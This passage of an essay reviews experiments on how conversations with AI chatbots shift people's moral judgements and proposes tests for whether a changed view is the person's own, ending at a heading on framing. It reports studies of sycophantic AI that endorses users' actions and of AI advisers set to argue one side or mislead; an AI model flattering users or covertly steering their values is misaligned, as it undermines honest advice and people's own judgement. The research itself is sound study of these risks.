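Neither Ikeda nor Tamura and colleagues found that trust in AI made people more likely to change their minds, although people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in the conspiracy experiments. Self-doubt mattered more than trust. Ikeda's participants were more likely to report that advice had changed their answer if they generally worried about making wrong decisions. In the Japanese counter-argument experiment, people who had found a dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse their judgement. This is a problem for compressed deliberation, because people usually deliberate about questions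 they find difficult.

### Pushing judgements up and down

The trolley experiments had people read a fixed text. The experiment with the supposedly neutral ethics coach, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults in Hong Kong speak to a chatbot that replied in writing. They rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class.

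Each participant rated an act, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the act again. For four acts, the ethics coach discussed the act and pushed the rating towards the middle of the scale. For the other four, a second chatbot made small talk, for instance about whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again. The average ratings were as follows.

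| What the chatbot did | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Made small talk | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The first row covers fewer people because 21 participants had rated every act they discussed 5 or higher, so the coach never argued for a stricter view with them. When it did argue for a stricter view, ratings immediately rose by 1.25 points. Arguing for leniency lowered them by 0.50 points, and small talk hardly changed them.

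### Regression to the mean

In the Hong Kong experiment, the coach always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and ratings may also drift there by themselves. Suppose a student's settled view of the manager is about 6, but on any given day she might answer anything from 4 to 8. If she answers 8, her next answer will probably be lower, even if she has talked to nobody. A group of high ratings will include many like hers, so their average will tend to fall when researchers ask again. Low ratings will tend to rise for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

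The study's overall measure of persuasion makes the problem worse. It counts any movement towards the middle as a success after a conversation with the coach, but after small talk it averages rises and falls, which can cancel out. So if ratings changed only at random, the coach would get a positive score and small talk a score near zero.

To deal with this, the researchers split the small-talk ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below, and compared each group with the matching ratings from the coach's conversations. Over the five minutes, ratings shifted in the coach's conversations but not in the small talk. This immediate shift looks real, though the evidence was fairly strong for the stricter view (p = 0.008) and borderline for the more lenient one (p = 0.045, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 22 times if the coach had no effect).

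The follow-up is less convincing. In the two weeks after the conversation, small-talk ratings that had begun above 5 fell significantly, which the researchers attributed to regression to the mean. Ratings that the coach had pushed down did not change significantly over the same period. The researchers treat this contrast as evidence that persuasion lasted, but it means that the gap between the two groups was shrinking. They compared ratings at the end of the conversation with ratings at the follow-up. They did not compare the original ratings with the follow-up ratings in matched groups, which would have shown how much of the gap was left. A simpler design would have avoided this problem by randomly choosing which way the chatbot pushed each rating, as Costello and colleagues did with conspiracy theories.

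The paper's abstract also reports that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks. The averages moved a little further, but the differences between the end of the conversation and the follow-up were not statistically significant. The growth in the standardized effect also depends partly on the calculation. For the stricter view, the paper gives 1.58 straight after the conversation and 2.27 at the follow-up, but dividing each change by the pooled standard deviation of the two ratings gives 0.95 both times. The average change was larger at the follow-up, but the ratings had also spread out, from a standard deviation of 0.90 before the conversation to 2.02 two weeks later.

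### What changed, and whether people noticed

Participants also rated how severely each wrongdoer should be punished. Just after the conversation, the coach had shifted these ratings slightly more than small talk had, but two weeks later there was no overall difference. The researchers note that they told the coach to change ratings of immorality, not punishment, and that psychologists treat punishment as a separate response built on earlier moral judgements. Still, the result limits what we can conclude from the experiment. A student who now rates the manager's favouritism 7 instead of 8, but would punish him just as much, may have changed how she uses the scale more than what she thinks. The citizens deciding on animal suffering will vote on a law, which is closer to judging punishment than to rating immorality.

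Participants rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that they did not notice the coach's influence. One chatbot discussed whether an act was immoral and the other chatted about pets, so it is unclear what a "convincing" rating means for the second. The researchers might have learned more by asking participants whether they thought the chatbot had been trying to change their minds. In Krügel and colleagues' study, 80 per cent of participants thought the advice had made no difference, which is much better support for the claim that people often miss an AI's influence.

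### Separating rules from outcomes

People can give the same answer to a trolley question for different reasons. Someone who approves of pushing the stranger may care a great deal about saving five lives, or may not mind very much about killing him. In 2013 the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski published a method called process dissociation for telling these reasons apart. It estimates a person's utilitarian, or outcome-based, inclination to do whatever has the best results overall, and their deontological, or rule-based, inclination to refuse to do harm even when harm would have better results.

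Participants judge two kinds of dilemma. In an incongruent dilemma, a harmful act does more good than harm, so the two inclinations conflict. In a congruent dilemma, a similar act does too little good to justify the harm, so both inclinations count against it. For example, whether to throw an injured sailor out of a lifeboat is an incongruent dilemma if this would stop the boat sinking with thirty people in it, and a congruent one if it would only give the others more room to sleep.

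The method assumes that a person's outcome-based inclination governs her answer with some probability, U. When it does not, her rule-based inclination governs the answer with probability D, and when neither does, she accepts the harm. In a congruent dilemma either inclination is enough to make her reject the harm, so she rejects it with probability U + (1 − U) × D. In an incongruent dilemma she rejects it only if the outcome-based inclination fails to govern and the rule-based one does, which has probability (1 − U) × D. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves U, and D then follows:

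U = share of congruent harms rejected − share of incongruent harms rejected

D = share of incongruent harms rejected ÷ (1 − U)

Someone who rejects 8 out of 10 congruent harms and 5 out of 10 incongruent ones has U = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and D = 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 0.71. If she later rejects 9 congruent and 6 incongruent harms, U is still 0.3 but D rises to 0.86. She has become more reluctant to do harm without caring any less about results. D is undefined for someone who rejects every congruent harm and no incongruent one, because U is then 1 and the formula divides by zero.

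### AI with a moral theory

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used this method to test two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to reason from rules and the other from outcomes. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma in two or three exchanges with one of the two versions, assigned at random, and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more.

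The average scores in the table appear to be standardized, so 0 is roughly the average and a difference of 1 is roughly one standard deviation.

| AI version and inclination measured | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based AI: rule-based inclination | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based AI: outcome-based inclination | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based AI: rule-based inclination | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
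| Outcome-based AI: outcome-based inclination | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each version strengthened the inclination it had argued from and did not significantly change the other. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in rule-based inclination and by 0.98 in outcome-based inclination. Two weeks later, more than half of each gap remained (0.53 and 0.73), though the gain in rule-based inclination had shrunk significantly.

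The study's design cannot show that this persistence is a sign of "deep internalization", as Lyu and colleagues take it to be, because people judged the same 20 dilemmas three times in three weeks. Someone who remembered the AI's case for sacrificing the sailor could give the same answer again without relying more on outcomes in general. New dilemmas in the final session would have shown whether people had adopted a way of reasoning or 20 separate answers.

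The first study also lacked a group that judged the dilemmas three times without an AI, which makes it impossible to tell how much either version of the AI changed people's judgements. If practice alone would have made both groups somewhat more outcome-based, for example, the effect of the outcome-based AI would look larger than it was. Repetition alone cannot explain why the two groups moved in different directions, however, because both repeated the dilemmas equally often.

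The second study, with 274 Americans, included a group that had no AI. After talking with the rule-based AI, people were 0.77 standard deviations higher in rule-based inclination than that group and 0.75 lower in outcome-based inclination. The outcome-based AI raised outcome-based inclination by 0.67 and did not significantly change rule-based inclination. These are large effects, but this study had no follow-up. Lyu and colleagues' other experiment measured durability but had no unassisted group.

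After the dilemmas, participants in the second study rated 11 policies as if their local government were considering them, including abortion rights, compulsory organ donation and the torture of terrorists. Although the AI had discussed only the dilemmas, the researchers estimate that the rule-based AI, by strengthening people's rule-based inclination, made them less likely to vote for any of the 11 policies. Agreement with the abortion policy fell by an estimated half a point or so on a 7-point scale. The outcome-based AI had no significant effect of this kind on any policy.

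Oddly, the same AI turned people against both abortion rights and torture. Lyu and colleagues explain that people anxious not to do wrong often prefer to leave things as they are. Every policy in the study was new, so this preference would count against all of them. If the researchers are right, a rule-based adviser at the citizens' weekend could reduce support for a strict animal law without mentioning animals. But their statistical method assumes that the change in inclination caused the change in policy views. The researchers assigned the AI at random, not the inclinations, so other differences between people could explain part of the link.

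An AI's advice can follow a moral theory that nobody at the company chose. According to *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, ChatGPT's advice on the two best-known dilemmas in ethics became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Developers may have built in their own views, or the newer model may handle counting lives saved more easily than it handles rights.

### Advice on people's own quarrels

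Many people have asked a chatbot about everyday moral questions, such as whether they were wrong to shout at a friend. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them too much. They asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it over eight rounds with one of two versions of an AI. One version endorsed the person's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other was less flattering.

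Afterwards, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale than people who had talked to the less flattering one, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also thought the flattering version's answers were better and trusted it more. The sample is much larger than the one in Hong Kong, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. But they measured people's judgements only once after the conversation. Everyone also talked to an AI, so part of the gap may come from the less flattering version making people more critical of themselves.

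The flattering AI had no position of its own and sided with whoever was talking to it, but it still changed their judgements. In a deliberation, it would leave each citizen surer of what she thought at the start and shield her from the awkward cases that reflective equilibrium depends on.

### Judging a change without an answer key

Researchers can check whether an AI has left people better informed about conspiracy theories, because they know which theories are false. They have no such check for moral judgements. The Hong Kong coach raised low ratings and lowered high ones, but researchers could not tell from the data which set of ratings ended up closer to the truth, or whether there is a moral truth.

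Cheng and colleagues used public opinion as the standard for judging AI models' answers. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the 11 models they tested disagreed with that verdict in 51 per cent of cases. Agreement with the public is a useful check for flattery but a poor standard for the long reflection, which is meant to uncover mistakes that most people share.

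One way to test an AI's moral advice without knowing the right answer is to give similar groups opposite advice and measure how far apart their judgements end up. In the 2023 experiment with ChatGPT and the bridge dilemma, the gap between groups was 38 percentage points. If the dilemma has a right answer, ChatGPT argued for the wrong one about as persuasively as for the right one. A good adviser might also change people's minds a great deal, but it should not be equally persuasive in both directions.

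The dilemmas had no correct answers, so Tamura and colleagues had no false conclusion to rebut at the end of their experiment. They could only tell people this, that they had prepared an argument for each side, and that the AI had not shown anyone's judgement to be wrong. They did not measure whether anyone then returned to their first answer.

Some people return to their original judgement when they hear the other side. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then chose one of five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in a war. When the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, 30 cadets changed their answer, and the robot had about the same effect as the human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 changed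 their answer again, 16 of them returning to their original choice.

About half of these cadets returned to their original view after hearing both sides, which is partly reassuring. It is equally possible that many of them followed whichever advice they heard last. Everyone heard the recommendations in the same order, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Tossell and colleagues describe the change in the other 14 as lasting, but the cadets gave all three answers in one sitting, and nobody asked them again later.

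The experiments on moral judgements also cover a much shorter period than those on facts and politics. In Lyu and colleagues' first study, two weeks later people still showed about 70 to 80 per cent of the increase in the inclination their AI had encouraged. Belief in conspiracy theories had barely recovered after two months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect of political conversations with British adults remained after one month. No experiment has yet run long enough to show which of these patterns changes in moral judgement follow.

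Suppose the country deciding on animal suffering holds two weekend assemblies instead of one, each with 1,000 citizens chosen by the same lottery. One assembly has a rule-based adviser and the other an outcome-based adviser. Suppose also that the citizens' views on the animal law move apart by 0.9 standard deviations, as the rule-based inclinations of Lyu and colleagues' participants did, and that the threshold for supporting the law is halfway between the two averages. About 67 per cent of one assembly and 33 per cent of the other would then vote for the law on Sunday evening. Two weeks later, with a gap of 0.53 standard deviations, the figures would be about 60 and 40 per cent, and neither assembly could point to a factual mistake by the other.

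## How to tell whether a changed view is the person's own

Suppose a citizen arrives at a weekend assembly thinking that the law should give animal suffering a weight of 40 out of 100, and leaves thinking the weight should be 60. The assembly's AI adviser may have helped her see something she had missed, or it may have talked her into a view that someone else picked. Her rating is the same either way, so we can only tell the two cases apart by looking at how she changed her mind.

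Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Researchers can look for signs of both. Someone who inspects reasons should respond differently to good and bad ones, and someone who feels free to reject them should sometimes argue back. Researchers can also compare an AI's effect on people's views with the effect of a respected form of human deliberation, or tell people how the AI changed their minds and ask whether they still agree. This gives four tests:

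- **Reasons test:** does the change depend on how good the reasons are?
- **Resistance test:** do people argue back?
- **Comparison test:** does the AI move people as deliberation with other people does?
- **Endorsement test:** do people stand by the change once they know how it came about?

### The reasons test

Someone who judges an adviser's reasons for herself does not need to trust the adviser. Once Rahij had pointed at the window, Sonja would have seen the rain even if she thought he was usually wrong.

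If people treat an AI's moral advice this way, the reasons it gives should matter more than the AI's reputation. Landes and colleagues tested this in three studies in the United Kingdom. In the first, 189 people read six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice that GPT-4o had written in favour of either the selfish or the unselfish option. Participants then marked what should be done on a slider from −50 (selfish) to 50 (unselfish).

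People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly. The researchers told half the participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and the other half that it came from Frederick Shields, a fictional philosopher with a PhD. Participants rated Shields as more reliable, but attributing the advice to him made no significant difference to their answers.

In the second study, researchers told 490 people that they were helping to test a chatbot called AdviceAI. Everyone judged a dilemma, asked AdviceAI about other problems, and then judged the dilemma again after reading its advice on it. AdviceAI answered the other problems sensibly for half of the participants. To give it a bad reputation with the rest, the researchers had it answer with nonsense. For example, when one person asked what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share, it suggested daily interpretive dance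 and at least three varieties of potted plant.

On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the sensible version of AdviceAI 38 and the useless version −33. But when both versions then gave the same competent advice about the dilemma, the two groups changed their answers by almost the same amount, about 18 points on average. After that one answer, the useless version's rating rose to about 1.

People might ignore an adviser's record because they judge its reasons for themselves, as Sonja did at the window, or because they go along with an answer that sounds competent. The third study, with 663 people, was meant to separate these explanations. AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option, accompanied by one of three kinds of text. Some people read good reasons, such as that the uncle would probably understand. Others read a neutral restatement of the dilemma, which was similar in length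 but gave no reasons. The rest read absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200.

The recommendation without reasons moved answers 6.9 points towards the selfish option. Good reasons were not significantly more persuasive than no reasons. Absurd reasons moved answers 6.9 points the other way, though the researchers had not predicted this and advise caution about it. They conclude that people check an AI's advice for obvious nonsense and, if they find none, follow it because it "seems good enough". In Krügel and colleagues' replication with the bridge dilemma, leaving out the justification also made no significant difference.

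If this is right, people's moral views mostly fail the reasons test. But there are two reasons to doubt that the failure is so complete. The first is statistical uncertainty. The group that read good reasons and the group that read no reasons moved by an average of 8.4 points across the two groups. The group with no reasons moved by 6.9, so the group with good reasons must have moved by about 10. A rough calculation from the published statistics puts the extra effect of good reasons between −1 and 7 points, so they may have added nothing or may have doubled the effect of a bare recommendation.

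The other doubt concerns the dilemmas. The reason to prefer $300 to $200 is obvious, so someone who reads "sell it for more" can supply it herself. She may change her answer because she has thought about the money again, not because she trusts the AI. The study had no group that reread the dilemma without a recommendation, so we can't tell from it how much rereading alone changes people's answers.

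The conspiracy experiments give a different result, perhaps because the AI's evidence was new to people. Costello and colleagues found that the AI's effect on belief was about 7 points smaller when it offered no evidence or counter-arguments. So the reasons test is most informative when people could not easily have thought of the adviser's reasons themselves.

A citizen who has heard only the good reasons on one side could still pass this test. To detect this, researchers would have to vary what the adviser leaves out as well as what it says. They could later give some citizens the omitted reasons and measure how much their views change. If the views change a lot, the citizens' earlier views depended on which reasons they had heard.

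### Moral testimony

Philosophers call it moral testimony when one person tells another what is right or wrong. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that someone who merely accepts such testimony may gain a true belief but lacks moral understanding, which is a grasp of why the belief is true. On her account, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in their own words and use the same reasons to judge a similar case.

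If the AI convinces a citizen that keeping hens in small cages is wrong and she understands why, she can work out what follows for larger cages or for farmed fish. If she has only accepted the verdict, she has to ask the AI again about each new case. Researchers can therefore easily test Hills's idea by giving people new cases to judge without the AI. Related research on factual beliefs is discouraging. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that people believed false claims less after talking with an AI but did not become better in the long run at telling true claims from false ones.

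Other philosophers think that critics of deference overrate understanding. David Enoch defends moral deference on the grounds that when people make moral mistakes, others often suffer for them. Suppose a woman knows that her friend judges some moral questions better than she does. If she insists on acting on her own judgement about them, she takes a larger risk of wronging someone in order to keep her view her own. At the assembly, the hens would bear that risk. Some writers on AI have gone much further. Landes and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Eric Dietrich as an example of the idea that machines could take over moral decisions completely.

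Enoch's argument is strong when a person knows that her adviser is more reliable than she is, but citizens don't know this about an AI on a moral question. People also seem to make little use of the evidence they have. In the second study by Landes and colleagues, participants had just seen AdviceAI recommend interpretive dance, and this hardly affected how far they followed its next piece of advice. Enoch's argument doesn't support this kind of deference.

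The disagreement with Hills also depends on what deliberation is for. If a country only wants the right law on hens, and could establish that an AI was better at finding it, deferring to the AI would be reasonable and it would matter little whose view the law expressed. If citizens also need to explain the law, apply it to cases nobody has discussed and notice when it has gone wrong, they need the understanding that Hills describes. Somebody planning a long reflection would presumably want both the right answers and that understanding, since people will have to apply its conclusions to situations nobody can foresee.

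### The resistance test

People argue less with AI than with one another. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who took the opposite side. The researchers told some participants that the partner was a person and others that it was an AI, but an AI wrote every reply and was instructed to change the participant's mind.

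People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly. They used fewer words such as "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own position, and were more likely to adopt the opposing view. An AI wrote the replies in both groups, so differences in argument quality can't explain the result.

Tomaino thinks people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little chance of doing so with an AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI harder to persuade than people, and many thought its position was hard-coded or that it couldn't truly hold an opinion. When the researchers told people that the AI could change its mind, or asked them to try to persuade it, they argued more and the AI's persuasive advantage shrank. Arguing protects people because each reply they make leads them to think of another reason for what they already believe.

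This is a bad sign for the weekend assembly. Its citizens come to learn from the adviser, so they will probably listen politely, and polite listeners seem easier to persuade. But arguing back is a doubtful sign of good reasoning, because on Tomaino's account it strengthens whatever view a person started with. A slaveholder who argued energetically with an abolitionist would pass the resistance test. The test can show that a person's own reasons played a part in the conversation, but not that those reasons were good.

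Arguing back may not work very well either. MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned an AI model's answer to a business problem. The harder they challenged it, the more forcefully its replies supported its original answer. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who argued for their own side against an AI still softened their position and came to see their opponents more favourably. The comparisons with groups that didn't use AI were weaker, so this result is little evidence of whether the AI was essential. Still, a person who has made her own case, heard the reply and changed her mind has a better claim to call the new view her own than someone who only listened.

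An experiment at the University of Michigan seems to contradict Tomaino. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* reports that 482 American adults each considered one of three personal dilemmas, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. They chose an answer, rated their confidence in it and read a reply from an AI that either agreed with their reasoning or challenged it. Agreement made people more confident. Disagreement did not significantly reduce their confidence, but it made them see the AI as more machine-like, worse at understanding emotions and less appealing to consult again about similar problems.

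Both findings could be true because the studies made different comparisons. Tomaino compared an AI with a supposed human who used similar arguments, while the Michigan researchers compared an AI that agreed with an AI that disagreed. An AI could have little effect on a stubborn listener and still have more effect than a person would. Tomaino's participants also had a conversation, while the Michigan participants read one reply. When Tomaino replaced the conversation with a message that people couldn't answer, the AI lost its advantage over the supposed human.

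The subject probably matters too. Hardly anyone minds being wrong about when to exercise, but a person who has just decided to leave an unfaithful partner may care a great deal about being wrong. In both studies, someone who doesn't argue may be listening with an open mind or may have stopped listening.

This doesn't fully explain the difference, because people in the AdviceAI studies also read a single message about a moral dilemma, and their views shifted. Perhaps this was because AdviceAI recommended an option in someone else's quarrel, whereas the Michigan chatbot criticised the participant's own reasoning. A long conversation may also persuade people who would dismiss a single reply. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48 per cent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked with human persuaders, depending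 on the group of persuaders.

If the Michigan result holds more widely, even a perfectly balanced adviser could distort a deliberation. Suppose an AI agrees with 500 of an assembly's 1,000 citizens and disagrees with the other 500. The first group becomes more confident and the second stays about as confident as before. On average, the citizens are now more confident, though no one has found a better argument.

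### The comparison test

Researchers have no agreed set of correct moral views to check against, but they can compare an AI's influence with a kind of influence that most people accept. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the questions in small groups, let them question experts who disagree, and then survey them again. The changes suggest how the public's views would shift if people had time to consider the questions properly.

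The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls, held between 2019 and 2023 with a total of 2,460 participants. Some were about national policy, such as paying every adult $1,000 a month, and others were about chatbots, such as whether they should ever behave like humans. They then recruited 4,088 Americans and had each talk to one of six AI models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed a topic from the polls and the rest talked about travel. Nobody instructed the models to persuade. Conversations on the poll topics averaged about ten minutes.

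For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after talking with an AI with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively associated, both for the national policy questions (p = 0.02) and for the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). There was no such association for people who had talked about travel. So ten minutes with an ordinary chatbot seems to move people in a similar way to a carefully organized event. This is the most encouraging result of the four tests.

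These p-values do not measure how strong the link is, and even a perfect correlation would not rule out a biased adviser. Suppose that a poll changes average support for three proposals by −0.3, −0.1 and 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and that an AI changes it by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The correlation is 1 because the AI's figure is always 0.5 points higher than the poll's, but the AI moves people in the opposite direction on two of the three proposals. Researchers therefore need to look at the size and direction of each change as well as the correlation.

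In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt say they would worry if the benchmark showed a correlation of zero or below, but they do not treat a correlation of 1 as the goal. They accept that an AI could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side, so they recommend using the benchmark alongside checks on accuracy and on how fairly a model represents different viewpoints.

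Opinions moved closer together after human deliberation but not after conversations with AI. In the national policy polls, the standard deviation of people's answers fell by 0.13 points on the 10-point scale. It rose by 0.11 after the AI conversations on the same questions, though this was not significantly more than the rise in the group that talked about travel (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and barely changed after the AI conversations.

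Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear. The Michigan result would fit this explanation. If agreement makes people surer of their existing views, people on opposite sides should move further apart. People who meet face to face, by contrast, have to deal with someone who disagrees.

Average changes can also hide how a deliberation works. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) ask whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom or moves everyone in parallel. They measure this with Kendall's rank correlation, tau. Tau is the number of pairs of people in which the same person gave the higher rating before and after the deliberation, minus the number in which the order reversed, divided by the total number of pairs.

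Suppose four citizens rate the weight of animal suffering at 20, 40, 60 and 80. If every rating rises by 10, all six pairs keep their order and Kendall's tau is 1. If the first and last ratings rise by 10 but the second and third change to 72 and 48, the average still rises by 10, but one of the six pairs reverses and tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

In two large online Deliberative Polls across 32 countries, Goyal and colleagues found that people's rank order by opinion changed more among those who deliberated than among those who only answered the surveys. An adviser that raised everyone by 10 points could match a poll's average without changing that order. In a real discussion, the same argument can impress one person and annoy another. If 1,000 people with different values all move by the same amount, it is hard to believe that their values had much influence on the change.

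Using human polls as the standard is open to objection too. Somebody has to choose the facts and experts for a balanced briefing, and Hewitt and colleagues admit that nobody can make this choice neutrally. Deliberative polling also comes from Western liberal democracy, and all their data came from the United States. Polls go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A different random sample might have changed its views differently. An AI might sometimes do better than a poll, for instance by supplying a fact the briefing missed, and the improvement would then show up as a warning sign on the benchmark.

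A further problem with compressed deliberation is that the test needs a slow human deliberation on the same question, which compression is meant to avoid. To find out whether the weekend assembly changes people's views the way a year of meetings would, the country would have to hold the year of meetings. It could do this for a few questions and trust the AI on similar ones. But the questions that people most want the long reflection to settle, such as what humanity should do with other star systems, are unlike any of the 65 proposals.

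### The endorsement test

A more direct approach is to tell people how their view changed and ask whether they stand by it. A researcher might tell the citizen who moved from 40 to 60 that someone had set her AI adviser to argue for a strict law, and show her what it had left out. If she is horrified and goes back to 40, the new view was probably never hers. If she says she has thought about it and still believes 60 is right, that may not mean the AI merely helped.

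Costello and colleagues came close to this test when they corrected people whom their AI had misled about conspiracy theories. Most of those people did not keep their new beliefs. But the correction both exposed the deception and rebutted the claims, so it is unclear which changed their minds. A cleaner test would reveal only how the AI had persuaded people, without rebutting its arguments.

Even a clean version of the test would be too easy to pass. Suppose the AI convinces the citizen that pain matters equally whatever kind of animal feels it. When she learns that it had instructions to argue for a strict law, she judges those instructions by her new beliefs, so she may well be grateful that the AI led her to what she now considers an important truth. In another assembly, an adviser with the opposite instructions convinces a man that an animal's pain matters very little. He learns about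 the instructions and is just as grateful. Both pass because the persuasion changed the beliefs they use to judge it.

The endorsement test can still detect some manipulation. Most people object to lies whatever they think about hens, so a person who learns that her AI adviser invented evidence has a reason to reconsider her new view that doesn't depend on the view itself. She also has a reason to object if the adviser exploited her guilt or fear. The test is worse at detecting a one-sided selection of good arguments. The more completely an AI has persuaded someone by fair-looking means, the more likely she is to pass the test.

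People are also bad at judging how their own minds have changed, as Krügel and colleagues' trolley experiment and the third study by Landes and colleagues suggest. In the latter, groups given good reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons agreed to about the same degree that they would have answered the same way regardless (p = 0.94), although absurd reasons had moved people in the opposite direction from good reasons or no reasons. People who read good reasons also said they had rethought their answers more than people who read none, even though their answers had not moved significantly further.

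How people feel about the conversation is no better a guide. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, participants found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower on most of these qualities. But the six models shifted opinions by very similar amounts. Someone who trusts a view because the conversation felt honest and thorough is relying on a feeling that had little connection, in this experiment, with how much opinions shifted.

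One improvement would be for a researcher to describe several kinds of AI adviser before the deliberation begins and ask each citizen which ones she would be willing to let change her mind. Many people would probably accept an adviser that presents the best case for each side, and refuse one that argues for a side chosen in secret. Her answer would then come from beliefs that the AI had not yet influenced. But those beliefs may contain the mistakes that deliberation should correct, and someone with a comfortable prejudice could rule out any adviser likely to challenge it.

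Another improvement would be to let the citizen talk for just as long to an adviser with the opposite instructions, and then ask again. If she returns to 60, this is better evidence than her first endorsement, though some people, perhaps including the military cadets, follow whichever adviser spoke last. The extra conversation would help because she can say from memory what she thinks of the reasons she heard, but not what she would think if the adviser had argued the other way.

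## How framing by an AI steers a deliberation

Most of the AI advisers described so far recommended something. An adviser can also steer people without recommending anything, because somebody has to decide what the question is, which answers to offer and how to word them. These choices can produce a framing effect, a change in judgement caused by how a question or its options are presented while the facts stay the same.

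### One disease, two descriptions

The best-known example of framing comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. Half the students saw the outcomes described as lives saved, and the other half saw them described as deaths.

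| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble | Chose the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | One-third chance that 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that 600 do | 22% |

If 400 of 600 people die, 200 live, so the two certain programmes are the same. The two gambles are also the same, and each saves 200 people on average, because it has a one-third chance of saving all 600. Yet support for the certain programme was 50 percentage points lower among students who read about deaths than among those who read about lives saved. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people avoid risk when outcomes look like gains and accept it when they look like losses, and that the wording determines which they look like.

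Some psychologists object that "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, since the sentence doesn't mention the other 400. On this reading, the students responded sensibly to an incomplete description, but the person who wrote it would still have decided the result.

The citizens deciding about animal suffering could face the same problem. On Saturday morning, they rated from 0 to 100 how much it should count, and their average was 48. The adviser could instead have asked how far the law should discount animal suffering compared with human suffering, from 0 (no discount) to 100 (ignore it completely). A citizen who answers 48 to the first question should answer 52 to the second. But discounting suffering sounds callous, so some people might choose a lower number. Suppose the average were 46, an invented figure, since nobody has tried these two wordings. The citizens would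 in effect be giving animal suffering a weight of 54, which is 6 points higher than before. A shift of that size raised support for a strict law from 46 to 58 per cent in the earlier example, but here it would happen without anyone hearing an argument.

The adviser makes many other choices of this kind. It could ask about the same law by asking how much more shoppers should pay for eggs. A gradual ban on cages looks extreme if the other options are milder, such as clearer labels, but looks like a compromise if the adviser adds an immediate end to all livestock farming. The adviser also has to put one option first. It could illustrate animal suffering with a hen in a cramped cage, a cow on a well-run farm or a mouse in a cancer laboratory. On Sunday it could accurately summarize the same conversations by reporting either that most citizens wanted stricter rules although some worried about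 prices, or that citizens disagreed about whether stricter rules justified higher prices.

Framing is harder to classify than the persuasion in the earlier experiments because an adviser can steer people this way without having a goal. Whoever instructed the Hong Kong ethics coach knew which way it would push, but a developer may not know that a model tends to put one option first.

### The framing habits of language models

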